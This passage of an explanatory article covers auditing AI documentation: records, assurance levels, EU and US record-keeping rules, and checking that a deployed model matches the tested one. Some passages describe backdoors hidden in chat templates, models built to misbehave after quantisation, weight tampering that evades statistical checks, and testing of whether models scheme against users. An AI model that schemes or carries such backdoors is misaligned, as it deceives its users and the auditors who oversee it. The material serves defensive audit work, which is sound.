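# Auditing AI documentation: model artefacts, prompt histories, MLOps records and red-teaming evidence

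## What an audit of AI records examines

Auditors of AI documentation check the records that an AI system's developer and operator kept about it, usually to judge the risks of using it. These records include the files that make up the model, the instructions engineers gave it, logs from the software that trained and deployed it, reports of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, accounts of what went wrong in use, and the minutes of the committee that approved its release. Auditors usually start work after the events they are examining, so their conclusions depend on how much of this material survives and how far they can trust it.

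Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A retail bank offers its customers an assistant called BankGPT, which answers questions about mortgages. The assistant can explain products, estimate what a customer can afford and direct the customer to the right staff, but human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. It runs on a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate replies) from an outside provider. After a model risk committee approved the model and the training data, the bank fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. Engineers then set up prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each customer's question, and chose the settings that control how long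 and how varied the answers are. They also connected the model to the catalogue of current rates and eligibility rules, and added filters against clearly inappropriate content. At first, the bank used a feature flag (a switch that turns a function on for chosen users) to limit the assistant to some web and mobile users. The bank released later updates through its automated release pipeline.

Months later, a branch loan officer escalates a complaint. A customer had followed the assistant's guidance, and the bank's underwriters then found the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. The risk and compliance teams have to establish whether the assistant was working within its intended scope and whether staff had followed the deployment controls. They need to know which fine-tuned version was answering in that channel on the day it advised the customer, which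 prompt template and settings were in force, which feature flags were on, and what approvals had been given. They also need to know about any emergency fix and who authorised it. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, pipeline logs, configuration files and email threads.

### Documents and records

A document describes a system or sets out what should happen, while a record is made at the time and shows what did happen. A bank's release policy is a document, and the pipeline's log entry for the release of a new version is a record. The difference depends more on use than on format. A configuration file on its own describes an intended set-up, while its version history records who changed the set-up and when.

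A model card is a document that briefly summarises a model's capabilities, evaluation and limitations in a standard form. Even an accurate card may not help the bank, because developers compile it by hand from internal notes and dashboards, usually for a particular release, and the bank is asking about an ordinary day some time after one. Much of what the bank needs to know also concerns things it added itself, such as the template and the link to the product catalogue, which the provider's card for the base model would not cover. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the underlying problem configuration drift. The same saved model can behave quite differently after a change to its standing instructions, filters, data sources or tools, so a finding about one configuration may not hold for the one that customers used.

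Engineering tools keep more detailed records. Experiment trackers log the dataset, code version, training parameters and results of each run, mainly so that developers can reproduce their work. Ojewale and colleagues point out that these logs often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why. The bank might therefore be able to prove which version was running but not that anyone had approved it. Even with complete records, which establish the order of events, the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to work out why this customer got bad advice.

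Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, the same year that Matthew Arnold and colleagues published FactSheets, a form of supplier's declaration for AI services. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, appeared in a computing journal in 2021 and proposed similar documentation for training data. All three were meant to inform people outside the development team. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues addressed the development process itself with an end-to-end framework for auditing algorithms inside the company that builds them. Five people, including Raji, Mitchell and Gebru, worked on both the model-card paper and the audit framework. Developers now also publish system cards, which describe a whole product, but Ojewale and colleagues regard these as snapshots too.

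### Auditors and levels of assurance

In an audit, someone who did not do the work systematically checks claims or practices against stated criteria. For the bank, the criteria might be the scope that the committee approved, the mortgage policies and the release procedure. Without criteria, a reviewer could describe what happened but could not judge whether it was acceptable. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that a certain template was live on a certain day. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or an organisation, for example by assessing whether the assistant generally gives sound mortgage advice.

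Internal auditors serve the organisation they examine but report directly to its board, which gives them some independence from the teams whose work they check. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that a company may outsource this role in part or in full, so the reporting line defines it better than the employment contract does. External auditors give assurance to people who cannot see inside the company. Internal staff can examine sensitive files without taking them outside the company's security perimeter, and they can follow a problem until someone fixes it, but outsiders may doubt a company's assessment of itself. External auditors have more credibility but often less access. When they do see non-public material, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope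 and publication of the assessment. The risk and compliance teams in the mortgage case may not count as auditors if they helped to design the controls they now review.

An auditor provides assurance, which the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary comparison 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards to 2017 Standards* (2024) defines as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence about an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes when compared with established criteria. Assurance comes in two degrees. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, defines both in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information under review is materially wrong.

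For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion in positive form. In the bank's case it might read: "In our opinion the configuration in use on that date was, in all material respects, the one the committee approved." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a conclusion in negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the configuration differed from the approved one." The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the international standard, describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and limited assurance as substantially lower, in its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). That guidance concerns sustainability reports, but the two levels of assurance have the same meaning across the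 board's standards.

In limited assurance, the auditor plans in advance to do less work, but still enough for the result to be meaningful to readers. If an auditor planned to do more but could not get the evidence, and a qualified conclusion (one with a stated exception) would not be enough for readers, the standard requires the auditor to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. Gomez and colleagues are more lenient when a company cannot give access to technical material. They would have internal auditors provide only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. The stricter rule seems safer for outside readers, who may see the words "limited assurance" and miss the explanation.

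Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels for the companies that build the most capable models. A first-level audit takes a few weeks to a few months and relies largely on querying the model from outside, along with written statements from the company and some staff interviews. A second-level audit takes months and adds samples of training and testing logs and records of governance decisions. The auditors also repeat some of the company's own evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described. Audits at both levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The upper two levels aim to rule out deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues considered them not yet feasible in January 2026.

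### Design and operation of controls

Much of the evidence an auditor looks for in the records concerns controls, the rules and mechanisms a company relies on to limit risk. A control can fail because it was badly designed or because people did not follow it, and auditors test for the two separately. The clearest statement of the difference is in *AS 2201*, a financial auditing standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under this standard, auditors test design effectiveness by checking whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. They test operating effectiveness by checking whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has that competence and authority.

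Suppose the bank requires a sign-off before any new prompt template reaches customers. To test the design, an auditor reads the procedure, talks to the engineers and follows one change from request to release. This alone may reveal, for example, that emergency fixes bypass the sign-off. To test the operation, the auditor samples template changes from the audit period and looks for an approval dated before each release. The auditor could also submit an unapproved dummy change and see whether the pipeline blocks it.

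The PCAOB ranks methods of testing a control from least to most persuasive: inquiry, observation, inspection of documentation and re-performance of the control. It does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence. A single lapse does not automatically make a control ineffective, since no control gives absolute assurance. The ranking suits AI systems well in one respect, because an auditor can often re-perform an automated check exactly. It is harder to apply to a committee's judgement that a model was safe enough, because there is little record of that judgement besides the minutes.

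In practice, controls often fail in operation. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, where investigators found that the company had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities. In a sample audit finding from the same paper, the fault lies in a control's design. A company's standard retention rule worked as intended but purged key data before an investigation began, leaving too little of the relevant conversations in the incident logs for investigators to work with.

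### Four types of information

What an auditor can test depends on the access the company gives. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) sorted the possible sources of information into four types in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Gomez and colleagues used these types to work out what an audit loses when a company withholds each one.

Structural information, such as organisation charts, board minutes and policies, shows how an organisation intends to govern itself. Most of it is not very sensitive. An auditor needs it to plan the audit properly and to tell who was accountable for a decision, but cannot tell from it alone whether the organisation governs itself as intended.

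Procedural information covers the internal procedures and system documentation that put policy into practice. If a company withholds it, the auditor can compare controls only with high-level policy and cannot judge whether their design is adequate. Procedural information alone can sometimes support a useful but narrow conclusion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could fine-tune its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous levels of capability. METR based its recommendations on the documentation, without access to the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and without running its own tests.

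Operational information concerns daily practice, and auditors get it from interviews, incident records and walkthroughs, in which they trace a piece of work from start to finish. Without it, they can assess only how a process is designed. They can confirm, for example, that a sensible sign-off rule exists, but not whether engineers follow it. Even auditors with access may get an incomplete account. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back in interviews for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement, and that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

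Technical information comes from the model and the system around it, and includes weights, evaluation results, system logs and infrastructure settings. Assurance and security conflict most over this material. Gomez and colleagues conclude that withholding it eliminates assurance about the model itself and severely weakens assurance about the surrounding system, yet a leak of the weights could do catastrophic harm. They recommend partial solutions such as clean rooms, closed environments where auditors can examine files but not copy them out. As a precedent, they cite the access OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that studied whether the o3 and o4-mini models would scheme against their users. OpenAI let Apollo read the models' hidden reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate.

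The boundaries between the types are loose. Both papers mention logs under procedural information but list system logs as technical. Sensitivity also varies within a type. Homewood and colleagues class querying a model as technical access, yet anyone can query a public model. The account of how each missing source weakens an audit rests on auditing standards and a few cases, because nobody has yet measured the effect. The scheme still helps readers assess an audit report. If the auditors list only policies and procedures among their sources, they have no basis for claiming that the controls worked.

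### Evidence by phase

Gomez and colleagues also give examples of the evidence an internal auditor would need for reasonable assurance at each phase of a model's life. The table below condenses their list and shows which question an auditor can answer with each kind of record.

| Phase | Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board and risk committee minutes | Did a release go ahead despite unresolved safety concerns? |
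| Data | Lineage records for training data | Which source lies behind a troubling output, and did the filters miss it? |
| Data | Filtering logs | Did filtering remove the known kinds of harmful content? |
| Development | Saved model weights | Is the model in use the same one that passed the safety tests? |
| Development | Change logs for code and configuration | Did anyone make unauthorised or undocumented changes? |
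| Pre-deployment testing | Unredacted red-teaming reports | Which attacks succeeded, and did the fixes address the cause or only the specific prompts? |
| Pre-deployment testing | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Did the testers try hard enough to bring out what the model can do? |
| After deployment | Audit trail and security logs | How did the controls perform when someone attempted an attack? |
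| After deployment | Incident reports | Did each incident lead to a change in the model, the controls or the policy? |

The list reflects its origin in work on catastrophic risk at the leading AI developers. It has no separate row for prompt templates or generation settings, although the bank needs both. The nearest entry is the change log for configuration files. A bank would also hold only part of this evidence, because the training data and original weights of its base model belong to the provider. An auditor of the mortgage assistant could trace the fine-tuning and deployment from the bank's records but would depend on the provider for everything before that.

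## Which records laws and standards require

Many of the records an auditor needs survive only because a law or contract requires someone to keep them. The most detailed obligations are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider supplies an AI system or puts one into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its own authority. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model can be both.

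The act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as evaluating people's creditworthiness. BankGPT estimates what a customer can afford but leaves lending decisions to human officers. The bank could argue that this does not amount to evaluating creditworthiness, and a supervisor could disagree. The classification matters to an auditor because the act requires a technical file and automatic logs only for high-risk systems.

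### Technical documentation

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents. The file starts with the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. It then explains how the provider built the system, including how it used, integrated or modified any pre-trained model. The provider must give the reasons for its main design choices, describe where the training data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned it, and state how accurate the system is for the groups it is meant to serve. The file also covers human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management and the plan for monitoring the system after release.

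Most of these items are documents. The annex comes closest to requiring records in point 2(g), on testing, where the provider must include the test logs and all test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The date lets an auditor check that a test came before the release it supports, and the signature identifies someone to question. The logs are more useful because an auditor may be able to recalculate the reported scores from them.

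Point 6, on changes over the system's lifecycle, is much looser. The provider must describe the "relevant changes" it made, but the annex does not define relevance or require the date of a change or the name of the person who approved it. A sentence stating that the bank revised its prompt templates in the spring might be enough, although the investigators in the mortgage case needed the exact template in use on a particular day. The annex is stricter about changes the provider planned in advance, which need a detailed description and their own signed test reports.

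### Logs and retention periods

The EU AI Act relies on logs for evidence of how a high-risk system behaves in use. *Article 12* requires such a system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation.

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to decide which events are relevant. A bank could log every conversation but not record which version of the prompt template was used.

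Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same six-month minimum under Article 26(6), as the appliedAI Institute explains in its record-keeping guidance. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation and quality management system documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system's release.

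Test logs belong to the technical file and so must be kept for ten years, while logs from real use may be deleted after six months. If a mortgage customer complains only after missing a payment in the second year, a provider that kept records for the minimum periods could show how the assistant performed in testing but not what it told this customer. An auditor could argue that six months is too short for advice on a loan that lasts decades, because the retention period must suit the system's purpose. Financial institutions that are providers must also keep the logs and the technical file as part of the documentation required by financial services law, which may set longer periods.

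### Who may see the records

Many high-risk systems reach the market without anyone outside the provider examining the file. Providers of most Annex III systems, including credit-scoring tools, assess their own conformity with the act. Notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to assess conformity, are involved mainly with certain biometric systems and with regulated products.

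When a notified body assesses a system, Annex VII of the EU AI Act gives it access in stages. The body starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary, also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It may ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means, on a reasoned request, and subject to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property.

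A notified body could therefore certify a system without examining the model's weights, although it can test the system's behaviour from outside. An auditor relying on such a certificate should find out what the body examined and tested. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits and must assess any change that could affect the system's compliance.

National market surveillance authorities check systems that are already in use. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives them full access to the documentation and data sets that their tasks require. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if audits and tests based on the provider's material have proved insufficient. For a bank's lending system, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. These provisions give no access rights to an auditor whom the bank hires privately, whose access depends on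 the contract.

### The postponement of July 2026

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The regulation's opening recitals attribute the extra burden on companies to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment arrangements.

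A system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. To decide whether an older system has changed significantly, an auditor needs a record of its earlier design and later changes, but the act did not oblige its provider to keep one.

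The regulation also reduces paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category but are still fairly small. They may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The required elements remain the same, so the effect on auditors will depend on how much detail the form requires. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also meet some quality management requirements in a simplified way.

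Other amendments could give auditors more evidence. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and assistance it needs to comply. This requirement still applies to suppliers of general-purpose models who release them under an open-source licence. If BankGPT counted as high-risk, the bank would need such an agreement with the company behind its base model. An auditor should ask for the agreement early because it determines which of the supplier's records the bank can obtain.

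The Commission's AI Office has also gained stronger powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. During inspections it can copy records and seal premises, and it may appoint outside auditors to help. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose penalties, but the minimum retention period for logs is only six months, so whether the evidence still exists could depend on an early retention order. Its exclusive authority does not cover lending systems that a financial supervisor already oversees.

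### General-purpose models

The base model on which BankGPT is built is covered by separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as components of other systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models have had to comply with these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

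The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, computing resources and energy use, as well as where the data came from and how they filtered it. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm, must also document their evaluation strategies and results, any red teaming measures, and adaptations such as fine-tuning. The annex does not require them to keep the attack prompts or the model's responses, so a provider could meet this duty without preserving the evidence an auditor would need to re-examine a finding.

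Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*, model providers must also give information to companies that build on their models. The bank has a right to some documentation even if its assistant is not high-risk, but the annex covers a description of the model, not the provider's internal records.

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will treat adherence as demonstrating compliance, which reduces signatories' administrative burden.

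The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers documentation for all general-purpose models. Signatories fill in a standard form, update it when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. An auditor can therefore compare successive descriptions of the same model. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories must normally respond within 14 days when a company building on the model makes a justified request for more information. They also commit to keeping the documentation as evidence of compliance and protecting it from unintended changes.

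The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show an outside reader what a test looked like but are far too few to confirm a reported success rate.

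### State laws in the United States

US federal policy relies on voluntary commitments, so the binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, come from the states. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

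Developers in California may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or cybersecurity. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Keeping this information makes a later check possible, but the requirement does not give outside auditors a right to see it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, so a gap between the framework and the internal records can have legal consequences.

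New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

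| State law | Published safety framework | Annual independent audit | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | January 2027 |

None of these laws would apply to the bank in the mortgage case unless it trained frontier models itself. They would affect the bank's auditor indirectly, by making more information about the base model's supplier public.

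### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Its four commitments centre on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

The accord had no dates at first, but in early December the companies agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

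Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The timetable also doesn't specify what they must examine, so a company could keep its pledge by signing a contract on 31 December, whatever records it covered. Auditors need criteria to audit against, but the companies don't have to settle their minimum standards until a month after hiring the auditors. An auditor could use that month to help plan the work, but helping to write the standards would compromise its independence.

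Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the related objection that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for assessors. The concern is still sound, because the value of an audit report depends largely on its scope and the assessor's independence.

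### Voluntary standards

Companies can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI work. A company that follows it must document its risk assessments and the effects its systems may have on people and society. It must also produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies any it has left out. Auditors can use this statement as a starting point for deciding which controls to test.

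The standard's controls cover technical documentation, the origin of data and event logs. The organisation decides at which stages of a system's life to log events, but it must log them at least while the system is in use. It also sets its own retention periods. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate and still delete logs that an investigator would later want, provided that it followed its own policy.

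ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements for their auditors' competence in AI and for the time they must spend on an audit. These requirements address part of Desai's objection by giving buyers of an audit some basis for judging the auditor. A certificate still concerns the organisation's management system and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

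The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on what companies tell the public. Its July 2026 draft, NIST AI 300-1, covers public documentation of datasets and models but not of whole AI systems. This narrower scope is practical because a model's developer can describe the model once for many customers, without knowing how each will use it.

People use whole systems, but documentation of a model cannot account for configuration drift in the products built on it. The EU's Annex IV would suit the mortgage case better because it covers the whole system.

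### Prompts and settings

Article 12, Annex IV and Annex XI do not mention prompts or generation settings. A provider might reasonably cover them under Annex IV's requirement to describe design specifications and "the relevance of the different parameters", but "parameters" could equally mean the model's weights. The recitals of the European Union regulation of July 2026 mention safe prompt design and prompt guardrails as possible safeguards against the generation of illegal intimate images, but contain no instruction to keep a history of those prompts or guardrails.

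The Code of Practice is more explicit. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to include the system prompt in their report to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the chapter's appendix on model testing gives two examples of ways to bring out a model's full capabilities: prompt engineering and changes to test-time compute, the amount of computation a model uses while answering. Signatories must also describe their evaluations, so some information about prompts and settings should reach the AI Office.

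These provisions leave out much of what an auditor needs. They apply only to the most capable models, and a system prompt in a report shows the wording at one time, without earlier versions or the reasons for changes. They also concern the model provider's own prompt, so the code does not explicitly require a bank that writes its own templates and sets its own temperature to keep a record of either.

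An auditor could still read Article 12 as requiring providers of high-risk systems to log prompt changes. The logs must help identify substantial modifications, and a new system prompt can change what a system does as much as a new model can. No authority can enforce that interpretation before December 2027, so an auditor who needs prompt histories sooner should require them in the contract.

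## Model artefacts and the identity of the tested model

A history of prompts and settings is of little use unless the auditor knows which model received them. Developers release several versions of a model under similar names, compress models to save money and replace individual components. An auditor therefore has to establish whether the tested model is the one in use. An auditor with access to the files of both models can compare them exactly, but one with access only to an interface has to infer the model's identity from its answers.

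### The parts of a deployable model

A deployable language model consists of several files, and a change to any of them can alter what users see. An inventory should have a separate entry for each component. Every entry needs the component's name, version and source, a cryptographic hash, the date it went into use, the evaluations that covered it and the systems that load it. The table shows what else to record.

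| Component | Function | Further details for the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Number format, originating checkpoint, hash of each file if the weights are split |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units the model processes | Vocabulary files and any units added later |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into a single input | Full text, and whether it sits in its own file or inside the weights file |
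| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights that modifies a base model | Hash of the base model, and whether engineers merged the two |
| Quantised copy | Stores the weights with fewer bits, to save memory and cost | Hash of the source weights, conversion record, separate test results |
| Safety classifier | Screens inputs or outputs, usually as a separate model | Threshold for blocking, and what happens when it blocks something |

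Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogued the traces that AI systems leave for criminal investigators. They list the base model separately from the fine-tuned one, because comparing the two can show what fine-tuning changed. They advise first identifying the components of the software around the model, then looking for each component's files.

An auditor can build or check an inventory in the same way. For BankGPT, the inventory would include the base model, the fine-tuned weights and the filters against inappropriate content. If another supplier provides those filters, it might update them without telling the bank.

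### AI bills of materials

Companies can keep this inventory in a machine-readable form called an AI bill of materials. It extends the software bill of materials, a structured list of a program's components, licences and dependencies. Two formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, have begun to include fields for AI.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source generator to produce CycloneDX files for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The generator scores completeness out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

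Every file had the fields the format requires, such as a serial number, but the average coverage of model-card fields was only 19.5%. Information about datasets appeared in 39% of the files, technical limitations in 17% and a safety risk assessment in 10%. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholders. An auditor who checked only that a bill existed and had the right format would have accepted nearly all the files.

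These bills came from public pages, and companies may hold better ones internally. Some gaps may also come from errors in the generator. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which seems implausible because intended use is a standard part of a model card. A more basic problem for checking identity is that none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues report on holds a hash of the model files, so even a bill with a perfect score would not help an auditor match it to the files on a server.

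### Hashing, signing and comparing files

The identity check starts during the evaluation, when the testers compute a hash of every file. They should hash the copy that the test software loads, since the file of the same name on a download page may later change.

Next, the testers put the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest, and sign it digitally. Anyone can then confirm who signed the list and that nobody has altered it. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification defines a format for signing the hashes of all files in a model's directory. It builds on Sigstore, a signing framework that verifies the signer's online identity and records the signature in a public log (*Sentry*, 2025).

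Finally, the operator hashes the files that the production servers load and compares the hashes with the signed manifest. Each server start is a good time to do this, and the operator should record each result with the date and the server's name. An auditor can then repeat the comparison on a sample of servers.

Operators do not always check a model's signature before running it. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking those signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. An add-on for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, can check a signature before the model starts, but only for workloads the operator has labelled. An auditor should ask which workloads have the label.

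File size can also discourage checking. Some models exceed a terabyte, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes conventional hashing as too slow to repeat at every stage of a model's life. It proposes hashing on graphics processors and arranging the hashes in a tree, so that after a change the operator rechecks only the affected parts.

The manifest should cover every component in the inventory. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign only the weights or the software package, which leaves templates and configuration files open to later changes. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use would prevent the attack described in that paper, which exploits those files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) also note that attackers can hide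 backdoors in a chat template without changing the weights.

A matching hash proves that two files contain identical bytes. It doesn't show that the model is accurate or safe, because a flawed model's files can also match their recorded hash. It also doesn't show whether a particular customer's question reached the server with those files. The auditor has to establish that from the routing logs.

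Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and that the findings lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An audit report can support this by listing the hashes of the tested files, so that readers can tell when a component has changed and the finding needs review.

### Converted and quantised copies

A hash mismatch does not prove that a model behaves differently. Engineers often convert a model to another file format, merge an adapter into the weights or quantise the model, and each of these steps changes the hash. Even trivial differences change it. One widely used quantisation tool writes the path of an input file into its output, so two people who run the same conversion in different folders can get different hashes.

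The original developer's signature therefore does not cover a quantised copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature proves only who published it, and the copy might not be a faithful conversion of the original. To restore the link, the person who makes the copy has to sign a conversion record that is detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work and obtain an identical file. Liu and Tsai conclude that it should identify:

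- the source weights, by their hash
- the recipe, meaning the number format for each part of the model
- the calibration file, which holds statistics on how much each weight matters
- the build environment, including the software version, compiler settings and type of processor
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

In August 2026, a study took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised copies, and found 198 suitable for analysis. None of them recorded the full build environment, so none had a complete conversion record. This is partly because the format has no field for that information. In 148 of the 198, only the environment and software version were missing.

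A bill of materials does not solve the problem of identifying the tested model. Many of the top-scoring models in the study by Erfan and colleagues were GGUF copies. None of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined, including CycloneDX, requires the calibration file or a description of the build environment detailed enough for someone else to recreate it.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. Using the tool's standard recipe and the inputs named in the model cards, they reproduced one file exactly. When they used the publisher's actual recipe and the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven on a standard x86 processor. The compiler setting determines how the processor rounds when it multiplies and adds, and changing it had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they checked.

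The calibration file was harder to reproduce. A new file made from the same text with the same software version matched none of the original's 186 entries exactly. Quantising the model with the new file produced different results for 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. The instructions for making a calibration file are therefore not enough to reproduce it, so a company has to keep the file itself.

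Liu and Tsai show that an auditor who accepts a rebuilt file because it is almost identical to the one in use can miss tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small, scattered edits without exceeding the differences that honest builds produce. With carefully targeted edits, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the tampering.

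Even an exact rebuild cannot replace a new test. Attackers can prepare a model that behaves normally until someone quantises it, and a conversion done in good faith will reproduce the hidden flaw. Ordinary quantisation can also make a model less capable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 models with 8-bit copies on competition mathematics problems. The smaller model's score fell from about 20% to 15%, while the larger model's hardly changed. Because the effect is difficult to predict, testers should repeat at least the safety tests and the main performance tests on the copy that goes into production.

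### Access only through an interface

Many companies rent a model through an application programming interface (API) and never hold its files. If the bank did this, its auditor could send prompts and read the answers but could not hash the model's files. The provider would also have a financial reason to substitute a smaller or quantised model, which costs less to run.

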